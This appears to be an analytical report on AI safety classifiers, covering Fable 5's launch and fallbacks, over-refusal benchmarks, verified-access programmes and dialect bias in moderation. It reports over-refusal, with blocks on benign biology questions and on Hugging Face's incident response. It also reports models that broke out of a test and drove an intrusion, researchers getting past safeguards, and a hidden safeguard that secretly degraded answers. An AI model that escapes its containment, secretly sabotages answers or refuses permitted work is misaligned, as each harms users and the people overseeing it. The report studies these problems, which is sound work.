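A threshold only divides a ranked list of requests, so moving it to block fewer harmless requests also lets more harmful ones through, and moving it the other way does the reverse. To reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, developers have to improve the ranking so that harmful and harmless requests overlap less.

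If b is the share of requests that are harmful, a stricter system is worth adopting when

b × (fall in miss rate) × C_miss > (1 − b) × (rise in false positive rate) × C_block

In SecureBio's tests of OpenAI's models, for example, the miss rate fell by 16.7 percentage points from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, while the false positive rate rose by 3.7 points. If those rates held on ordinary traffic, and missing a harmful request were 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, Astra's behaviour would be preferable only if more than about one request in 4,500 were harmful.

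Kumar and colleagues proposed a "no free lunch" hypothesis that guardrails cannot let less harm through without blocking more harmless content, making answers less useful or slowing the system down. They tested 22 configurations of commercial filters, downloadable guard models and general language models instructed to act as moderators. Their test sets included PHTest, which contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and SAGE, which contains artificially generated harmful requests.

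They report F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of cases caught. If every prompt in a set has the same correct label, a guardrail with an F1 score of F classified a fraction F / (2 − F) of the prompts correctly. The table shows some of their results converted this way, on the assumption that every PHTest prompt is harmless and every SAGE prompt is harmful.

| Guardrail | Harmless prompts blocked (PHTest) | Harmful prompts missed (SAGE) |
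|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | about 0% | 99.5% |
| Llama Guard | 5.6% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o, simple instructions | 4.9% | 11.3% |
| Mistral Large, simple instructions | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Mistral Large, detailed instructions | 21.1% | 4.3% |
| Mistral Large, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning | 29.8% | 4.1% |

Azure's filter blocked hardly anything, so it blocked no harmless prompts. Across the three Mistral rows, the results change as if a threshold were becoming stricter, although the researchers changed only the model's instructions. Detailed instructions reduced misses by about 3 percentage points but raised wrong blocks by about 12 points. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised wrong blocks by almost 9 more points, barely reduced misses further, and took more than five times as long.

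Llama Guard and GPT-4o don't fit the hypothesis so well, because GPT-4o made fewer errors of both kinds in these two tests and took about as long. Across all ten test sets, GPT-4o did better on the five harmless ones and on three of the five attack sets. So a given classifier has a strict trade-off between the two kinds of error, but some classifiers are better than others.

Results on one set of harmless prompts may not carry over to another. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails did reasonably well on PHTest, but its F1 score of 0.112 on a public collection of everyday chatbot prompts implies that it blocked about 94 percent of them. One reason for caution about the overall ranking is that Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose own commercial guardrail was among the best performers. The models they tested are also several generations old.

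### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) illustrates the safety margin of the company's cybersecurity classifiers with a line that runs from benign requests through ambiguous ones to harmful ones. The blocking boundary lies inside the benign part, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin is the band between that boundary and the ambiguous requests.

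The expected-cost rule justifies part of this margin, since a low threshold is right when misses do great harm. The rest protects against scoring errors, including those that attackers cause deliberately. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. If that behaviour lies within the margin, the attacker gets past the classifier but gains only something that was probably harmless. A wide margin therefore gives the provider some room for error, as long as attackers cannot find a jailbreak that also works on harmful requests.

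For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch.

### The launch of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave access only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released the more advanced Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards.

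The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, or using a model's answers to train a competing model. When they flagged a request, the user got an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and a notice of the switch. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, described the company as "deliberately more conservative" at launch in the Axios article *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. She expected fewer harmless requests to be sent to Opus over time.

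In cybersecurity, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive tasks, but those tests did not include attempts to evade the filters. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might seek help with highly dangerous research and the models had become better at real scientific work.

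One test used adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes into cells in gene therapy. Anthropic's Mythos-class models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It said it was accepting overly broad safeguards to release Fable sooner.

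Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05 percent of queries that Anthropic's classifiers refused in the Sonnet 4.5 trial, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests, fallbacks in 5 percent of sessions could mean that anywhere from 0.25 percent of requests (one per affected session) to 5 percent (all 20) were flagged. Overall flag rates also obscure differences between groups. In this case, biologists encountered a fallback almost every time.

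### The Amazon report and the export controls

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

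Anthropic then tested other models on the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could each find all of them, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had allowed routine defensive work. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison suggests that this miss gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

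Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more. The 99 percent figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

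If Anthropic was right about the danger, accepting this kind of miss would have been better under the expected-cost rule than blocking more ordinary programming. But the miss led to an order that took the product off the market. Providers are therefore likely to consider how governments react to a miss, as well as the damage an attacker could do with it, when they set their thresholds.

### Four categories of cyber use

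After the relaunch, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are trained to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
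| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, testing encryption protocols, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware, education | Allow, with any blocks counted as probable false positives |

The boundaries depend on how much each activity helps attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic blocks some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evading security software to test whether it works, because attackers gain far more from them. Low-risk activities tend to be defensive, so blocking a legitimate request does more harm than it would for prohibited techniques, and failing to block a malicious one does less.

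Some of the distinctions are hard to make from the text alone. Reverse engineering malware (taking it apart to find out how it works) is benign, while debugging it is prohibited. Both kinds of request can contain the same malicious code, so the classifier has to distinguish them by what the user wants done with the code.

A request can also change category while its wording stays the same. Finding a subtle software flaw is high-risk if only Fable can do it, but becomes low-risk once other widely available models can. The classifiers and their training data therefore need updating as competitors improve, or the filters will keep blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere.

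### The biology revision of August

The 85 percent fall in biology fallbacks came from a new classifier that Anthropic introduced on 7 August. Users could expect Fable 5 itself to answer most everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework, and clinicians could get more help from it. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the model that answered flagged biology requests.

The work took several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, and experts inside and outside the company then commented on the changes. The developers next produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful content and dual-use research.

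If Anthropic had only raised the old classifier's threshold, the blocked requests with the lowest scores would have got through first, whatever they were about. If the old classifier gave a patient's question about a blood test and a virologist's question about a dangerous pathogen the same high score because both were clearly biology, no threshold could let one through and stop the other. A classifier trained on the new rules can give the blood test question a low score and the pathogen question a high one, so the provider can answer the patient's question and still block the virologist's.

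Anthropic also loosened the boundary. It illustrates the change with a narrower safety margin, so some requests now get through because the company accepts slightly more risk. Readers can't tell how much of the 85 percent came from this and how much from better separation of harmful and harmless requests, because Anthropic did not publish the miss rate before or after the change. A classifier that "generally" catches harmful content could miss 1 percent of it or 10 percent. The company also gave no figures for how well the new classifier resists jailbreaks or what share of the remaining fallbacks are harmless.

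If the new classifier catches everything harmful that the old one caught, the 85 percent figure means that at least 85 percent of the old biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests affected requests the company now considers safe enough to answer.

### Arguments over the wide margin

Anthropic's main defence is its estimate that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after launch, which fits that estimate. During most of that time, programmers, analysts and other users had a model they would otherwise have been waiting for.

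The delay would not have helped biologists either. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before. A biologist whose request went to Opus 4.8 got the model they could have used the day before the launch. A wrong block therefore left them hardly worse off than no release would have, so the rule favours a low threshold.

Silicon Canals, a technology news site, objected that Anthropic marketed Fable 5 for scientific research, yet the model could not explain what a prion is without passing the question to a weaker model. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause disease, and any biology textbook has a basic explanation of them. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, conceded that Fable 5's safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Thezvi called them overeager and imprecise, and described them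 as designed mainly to avoid misses.

The filters also made Fable 5 hard for outsiders to assess. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent. Scores on tests with fallbacks partly measure Opus 4.8, so customers comparing products could not tell how good Fable 5 itself was.

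The disagreement depends partly on how long the wide margin lasts. For two months, it gave most users earlier access and left biologists no worse off than before. Keeping it for years would shut biologists out of the best available tools while other fields moved ahead. The August revision ended much of the blocking for patients, students and clinicians, but not for virologists, toxicologists and drug developers, who depend on Anthropic's programmes for vetted researchers.

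### Later versions and the November pause

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company widened the safety margin in cybersecurity because the new model was more capable, but that the filters still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

Both can be true if the classifier gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Blocking also fell because searching source code for vulnerabilities was now allowed. Anthropic had argued in July that defenders gain more than attackers from finding and responsibly disclosing flaws. Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

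Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that it blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally strong. As with the August revision, the percentage alone does not show that protection stayed the same.

The basic arrangement had not changed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most of the company's applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, but developers who use the model through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through recently expanded verification programmes.

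Three weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company paused because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches and will last until the classifiers improve. In that explanation, Amodei did not give a miss rate or flag rate that would meet the standard.

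In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would also delay training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company intends to use the time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and to improve its alignment. Some coverage confused this delay with the release pause, which concerns the filters around models that Anthropic could otherwise offer to the public.

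In June Anthropic responded to imperfect classifiers by widening the safety margin and releasing the model anyway. That becomes harder to justify as models improve. A more capable model makes each miss more dangerous, which calls for a lower blocking threshold and therefore more wrong blocks. Each wrong block is also a bigger loss for the user, who falls back from a stronger model to the same older one. Moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better classifier, and the provider can hold the model back until one is ready.

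## What a wrong block costs and how providers soften it

The harm from over-refusal depends on how often a system blocks harmless requests and how much each block harms the person affected. Researchers measure the frequency with collections of harmless prompts. The harm from each block is harder to measure and varies greatly. A student whose biology question is blocked can open a textbook, while a security team investigating a break-in may lose time it cannot get back. Providers try to reduce the harm by passing requests to a weaker model, answering in general terms or exempting professionals whose identity they have checked.

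### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Röttger and colleagues (2023) hand-wrote XSTest, an early and still widely used test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts containing words that often appear in unsafe requests, such as "kill" in a question about how to end a computer process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system instructions, fully refused 38 percent of the safe prompts.

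Cui and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* by having a language model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones and using other models to check the results. The benchmark has 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 especially hard ones. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (rank correlation 0.88). Zhang and colleagues (2025) added 16,000 prompts in 44 categories in *FalseReject* and found that over-refusal persisted across 29 newer models.

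These three tests were designed to measure whether a chat model itself refuses a prompt, but the same prompts can also test a separate classifier, which only labels them. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses XSTest this way, along with 1,699 prompts from WildGuardTest and 5,083 from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts of which about 7 percent are toxic. The company compared Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard, ShieldGemma and other guard models on the prompts alone. NVIDIA, whose own guard models were in the comparison, was a partner in the project, though Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent.

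The comparison gives each guard model's recall, which is the share of unsafe prompts it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of safe prompts it allows. The headline figure is an average F1 score, which can hide whether a model's errors are mostly misses or false positives. On XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, a guard model would have an F1 score of 0.89 if it caught every unsafe prompt but blocked 50 safe ones, or if it blocked no safe prompts but missed 40 unsafe ones.

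F1 also depends on how common unsafe prompts are. A guard model that flagged every prompt would score 0.62 on XSTest and only 0.13 on ToxicChat, despite behaving identically on both. A developer choosing a guard model for a clinic or a creative writing tool therefore needs to see the two rates separately.

In a finished product, either the model or its classifiers can refuse a request, so some tests measure the whole system. SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra and a small test of Claude Fable 5 both did this.

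### Exam questions that Fable 5 blocked

The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gives block rates from before Anthropic revised its biology filter in August 2026. The tester chose 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions. Opus 4.8, run through the same software, answered all of them.

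| Subject | Questions blocked by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to rebuild phosphocreatine, an energy store, after hard exercise.

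The overall rate of 36 percent mostly reflects the choice of subjects. A test with only high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine would have given 71 percent, and one with only mathematics, philosophy and econometrics would have given zero. The sample is also small, with fifteen questions per subject. Fable 5 blocked high-school biology more often than virology, which the tester emphasises, but a gap this large would arise about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal.

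Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so most of the blocks were not classifier mistakes in the narrow sense. The four virology questions that got through were closer to mistakes under that policy.

In this Claude Code test, a blocked question produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus. The tester warns that one such error can halt a larger job in which several AI agents work together, so a user can lose the whole job because of one wrong block.

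### What biologists and programmers lose

The August revision left the main restriction in place for professional biologists. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Legitimate research can require steps that a weapons filter is meant to catch. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

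Results from Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, give some idea of what these biologists cannot use. Anthropic had it design proteins that bind to 12 targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories confirmed that nearly 50 percent of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 percent in typical protein design today. Anthropic did not report results for the weaker Opus models on the same task, so the loss from falling back to them could be smaller than these figures suggest.

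In August, Anthropic also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). These subscriptions do not remove the filter, so Fable could still pass chemists' and biologists' research questions to Opus.

Programmers can trigger the cybersecurity filter during ordinary maintenance. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He eventually fixed it with GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download and run. Anthropic's rules allow users to patch known flaws, so the block looks like a classifier mistake, although his angry post doesn't include the exchange.

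On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. They are the same model, so apart from random variation between runs, the gap of 5.1 percentage points is a rough estimate of how much the safeguards lower the score. When the safeguards stopped a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 completed it, so the gap would probably have been larger without that fallback.

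### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later said that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had driven the intrusion after breaking out of a test.

Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and code for exploiting software flaws. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says such guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own computers.

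A later report from the company identified the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic classed analysing logs and reverse engineering malware as benign in the categories it published for Fable that month. If Hugging Face's requests were of these kinds, Fable's blocks were mistakes by Anthropic's rules. An October version of Anthropic's help page warned that its classifiers might interrupt malware analysis, and told professionals to apply for verified access.

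The incident shows that guardrails can block urgent defensive work, but not how often they do. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* claims that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face mentioned no delay in its disclosure and reported that its staff finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days. The staff also preferred to keep the log's stolen credentials on their own machines. The company said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, and advised other defenders to have their own model ready before an attack.

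### The "safety penalty" argument

Cisco Talos is the threat research group of Cisco, which sells security products. It uses "safety penalty" to mean the time defenders lose when a provider's guardrails refuse legitimate security work. Attackers avoid it by using open-weight models with few restrictions. Talos argues that the penalty was worth accepting when commercial models were far ahead, but that open models have now closed most of the gap in reasoning while commercial guardrails have become stricter.

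Talos wants security teams to control their own limits. It suggests they run their own models, rent computers from a company that adds no filters, or automatically send refused requests to a less restricted model. Its most speculative proposal is for companies in the same industry to pay for a shared model.

Open models also weaken the complaint, because a defender who has one ready that is nearly as good loses little when a commercial model refuses. Refusals do the most harm to small organisations that have no alternative, and on tasks that only the strongest commercial models can do, although blocking attackers also does the most good on those tasks.

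Cisco Talos gives no refusal rate for security work and advises organisations to measure their own. In a later newsletter, Talos describes testing 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security tasks. Higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses, but the newsletter doesn't give a rate.

Cisco has an interest in persuading companies to rethink their security systems. It also has better access to restricted models than most defenders. According to Cisco's *Shields up*, the company worked with Anthropic on Mythos Preview and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

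### How people react to refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied how people react to different kinds of refusal. Their 480 participants judged 3,840 query-response pairs. Some responses refused flatly, while others partly complied by giving general information without details someone could act on.

Partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The kind of response affected these perceptions much more than the user's motive for asking did. The researchers also found that nine language models rarely complied partially by default. This may be partly because reward models, which score answers during training, undervalued partial compliance.

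The results apply best to casual questions, because participants in a study have little at stake when a chatbot refuses. A general answer would have been little help to Hugging Face's staff, who needed to know what particular commands had done to their systems.

### What a fallback changes

A flat refusal gives neither attackers nor harmless users any help. A fallback gives both an answer from a weaker model, which is safe only if that model's help is acceptable even when the user is malicious.

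A fallback also lowers the threshold at which a provider should block. In the earlier example, where a miss was 999 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold was 0.1 percent. If a fallback does a fifth of the damage of a flat refusal, the threshold drops to 0.02 percent. The provider can justify diverting many more harmless people because each loses less.

How much users lose when a request falls back to another model depends on the gap between the two models, which can change quickly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7 percent and Opus 5 scored 29.0 percent. The difference is within the margin of error, and Fable 5's safeguards may have lowered its score. On tasks like these, users seem to have lost little by falling back to Opus 5. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent, so its users lost much more when their requests fell back to Opus 5.

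Developers who build on Anthropic's API can choose whether Fable 5 declines a flagged request or hands it to Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A refusal may be better for a company that has tested its product with only one model and doesn't want another to answer unexpectedly.

### Safe completions

OpenAI trains its models to give partial answers, which it calls safe completions. Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Older refusal training taught the model to judge whether the request was harmful and then comply or refuse. Safe-completion training instead judges the answer. During training, each answer receives a score for helpfulness and a score for safety, both between 0 and 1, and

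reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a user asks how much energy it takes to ignite a chemical mixture that could be used in a fireworks display or a bomb. A full answer might score 0.9 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles and recommends a licensed professional might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety, for a reward of 0.57. Training therefore pushes the model towards the general answer.

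Yuan and colleagues report that the method made models more helpful and safer, especially on dual-use requests, and that the remaining failures were less severe. However, a general answer can still help an attacker who combines it with information from elsewhere, and an expert may learn nothing new from it.

Safe completions depend on the model rather than on a guardrail. If an input classifier blocks the request first, the model cannot answer in general terms.

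### Verified access for security work

Penetration testers and criminals may send identical requests, so providers sometimes check the person as well as the text. Suppose one in 100 requests for a certain exploit comes from an attacker, and the system blocks any request with more than a 0.1 percent chance of coming from one. It should block requests for this exploit from unvetted users. If vetting makes attackers 100 times rarer among approved users, the chance falls to about 0.01 percent, and the system should answer the same request from them.

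Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, each of which includes the Mythos models.

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking software flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
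| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Defense Access covers the kind of work Hugging Face was doing in July. But even a two-day wait is too long during a break-in, so a security team would have to apply in advance.

Individuals may have to provide a passport or other official photo ID and take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says another company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary but does not copy them. Anthropic also uses these checks outside the programme. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that a policy that took effect on 8 July lets the company require ID and selfies from some users and collect templates of their facial geometry.

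Organisations applying for Red Team Access must also show that they do this work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with security certificates and a recent client reference or test report. It must also attest to security measures such as background checks and control over the devices its staff use. These requirements make it harder for attackers to steal or borrow a verified account, but they also favour established firms.

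Anthropic may turn down organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, or that operate where a government could compel access. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

### Data retention and the limits of approval

The programme normally requires Anthropic to keep users' data so that it can look for misuse. This is awkward for defenders because the logs of a break-in may contain working passwords. *Cyber Use Case*, an earlier application form, excluded organisations whose contracts barred Anthropic from keeping their data. Anthropic now admits them if they have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and plans to let eligible customers store the data themselves.

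Customers who stay out of the programme may still have their data retained. Since 9 June, Anthropic has applied a 30-day retention rule to prompts and answers for all Mythos-class models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It later allowed some business customers to use Fable without retention until the new storage system is ready.

Approval also has limits. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email from September, restricts the applicant to the uses described in the application. Approval covers only one organisation's account, and Anthropic can narrow or revoke it. The filters still block prohibited work such as building systems for controlling hacked computers, so they have to distinguish that from studying such a system after an attack. Anthropic warns approved users that some wrong blocks will continue.

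OpenAI introduced a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for their teams. Approval can greatly change what work a model will do, as Astra's results under the Daybreak Blue settings showed.

### Verified access for biologists

Access for biologists has developed more slowly. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, its Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled only its first participants, in partnership with the US government. The programme loosens the safeguards on professional research and development but leaves the others in place. At release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

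OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers factors including their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

An institutional programme can rely on existing checks such as safety committees and laboratory inspections. A scientist at a small company or a foreign university may have the same need but no way to apply. A classifier that recognised more of their work as harmless would help them more than a faster application process.

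### The hidden safeguards of June 2026

When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, users could see when it passed a biology or cybersecurity request to another model. According to Anthropic's system card, the model would instead "limit effectiveness" on requests about building advanced AI systems, including the design of training systems and specialised AI chips. This could involve changing the prompt or altering the model's internal activations, and users got no notice when it happened.

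Two days later, Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its explanation that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. The company said hidden safeguards could be narrower, allowing it to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

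There is some logic to intervening without telling the user. When a system announces each block, an attacker can reword a request, see whether it gets through and gradually learn where the boundary is. The provider may then add a wide safety margin, which catches more harmless requests. If the system gives no signal, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answer whether the safeguard intervened, which is slower and less certain.

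But secrecy makes each remaining mistake more harmful. A researcher who gets a visible refusal can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend days on a poor design or wrongly conclude that an idea doesn't work. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, so outsiders had no good way to check Anthropic's claim that there were very few.

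Dean W. Ball, an AI policy analyst, called the secret weakening of answers "shockingly hostile". Anthropic's reversal addressed the secrecy but kept the restriction itself, which some critics also opposed. Willison, a software developer and blogger, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. DeepLearning.AI argued that Anthropic was limiting customers' ability to build competing technology, which would remain a concern even if users knew about the restriction.

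### Notice and appeal

Social media companies have also had to choose whether to explain their decisions. Jhaver and colleagues (2019) studied 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* and found that when moderators explained why they had removed a post, the user who wrote it was less likely to have later posts removed. The study was observational, so moderators who gave explanations may also have differed in other ways.

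Explaining a block helps people who want to follow the rules, but it also helps people evade them, which matters more when the rules concern weapons than off-topic posts. A provider can reduce the risk by naming the broad subject that triggered the block without revealing the score or the words responsible. In June Anthropic promised that its API would return a reason for each flagged request.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires many online services to notify users of moderation decisions and let them appeal. If a platform removes a user's post, it must give a specific reason, disclose whether it used automation to decide and explain how to challenge the decision. Users have at least six months to file a free complaint, and the platform cannot rely entirely on automated systems to decide it. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body.

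These rules were written mainly for content that users post, so it's less clear how they apply when a chatbot declines to answer a question. But the EU has begun to apply stricter rules under the same act to ChatGPT, according to a news item in a Cisco Talos newsletter.

An appeal is also less useful for a blocked question than for a deleted post. A post restored a week later may keep much of its value, but Hugging Face's staff needed an answer within hours. A successful appeal would mainly have helped the next security team, if Anthropic used the corrected decision to retrain its classifier.

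## What content moderation research found about false positives and dialect

Social media companies used classifiers to find abusive posts years before AI companies put them around language models. Researchers who studied those older systems found that they wrongly flagged certain speakers most often. The best-documented case is speakers of African American English (AAE), a variety common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. Most of these classifiers look for "toxic", "offensive" or "hateful" language, and whether a phrase counts as any of these often depends on who is speaking to whom.

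### How a classifier comes to penalise a dialect

Dialect bias can start when researchers collect posts for training. By one estimate, abuse makes up between 0.1 and 3 percent of tweets, depending on the kind, so a random sample of 10,000 tweets might contain as few as ten examples. To find more, researchers often search for keywords such as slurs, and some of these words are much more common in one dialect than in another.

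*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) compared tweets by people who mostly wrote in African American English with tweets by people who mostly wrote in English associated with white Americans. A form of the n-word that many Black speakers use casually appeared in about 2.25 percent of the first group's tweets and 0.15 percent of the second's. A search for that word would therefore pick up the first group's tweets at about 15 times the rate of the second's, but would still miss about 98 percent of the first group's tweets.

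The annotators who then label the posts are often crowdworkers who see a short text without knowing who wrote it or for whom. An annotator who doesn't know the dialect may take a greeting between friends for an insult. The "offensive" labels then correlate with the dialect's words and spellings, and a classifier trained on these labels learns to treat both as evidence of abuse.

The invented counts below show how this produces a gap in false positive rates. Both groups of posts contain the same amount of real abuse, and the annotators catch all of it. They also mislabel 30 percent of the harmless posts in the dialect and 5 percent of the other harmless posts.

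| | Posts in the dialect | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in the training set | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful posts, all labelled offensive | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless posts labelled offensive | 270 | 45 |
| Harmless posts labelled harmless | 630 | 855 |
| Share of all posts labelled offensive | 37% | 14.5% |
| False positive rate of a classifier that copies the labels | 30% | 5% |

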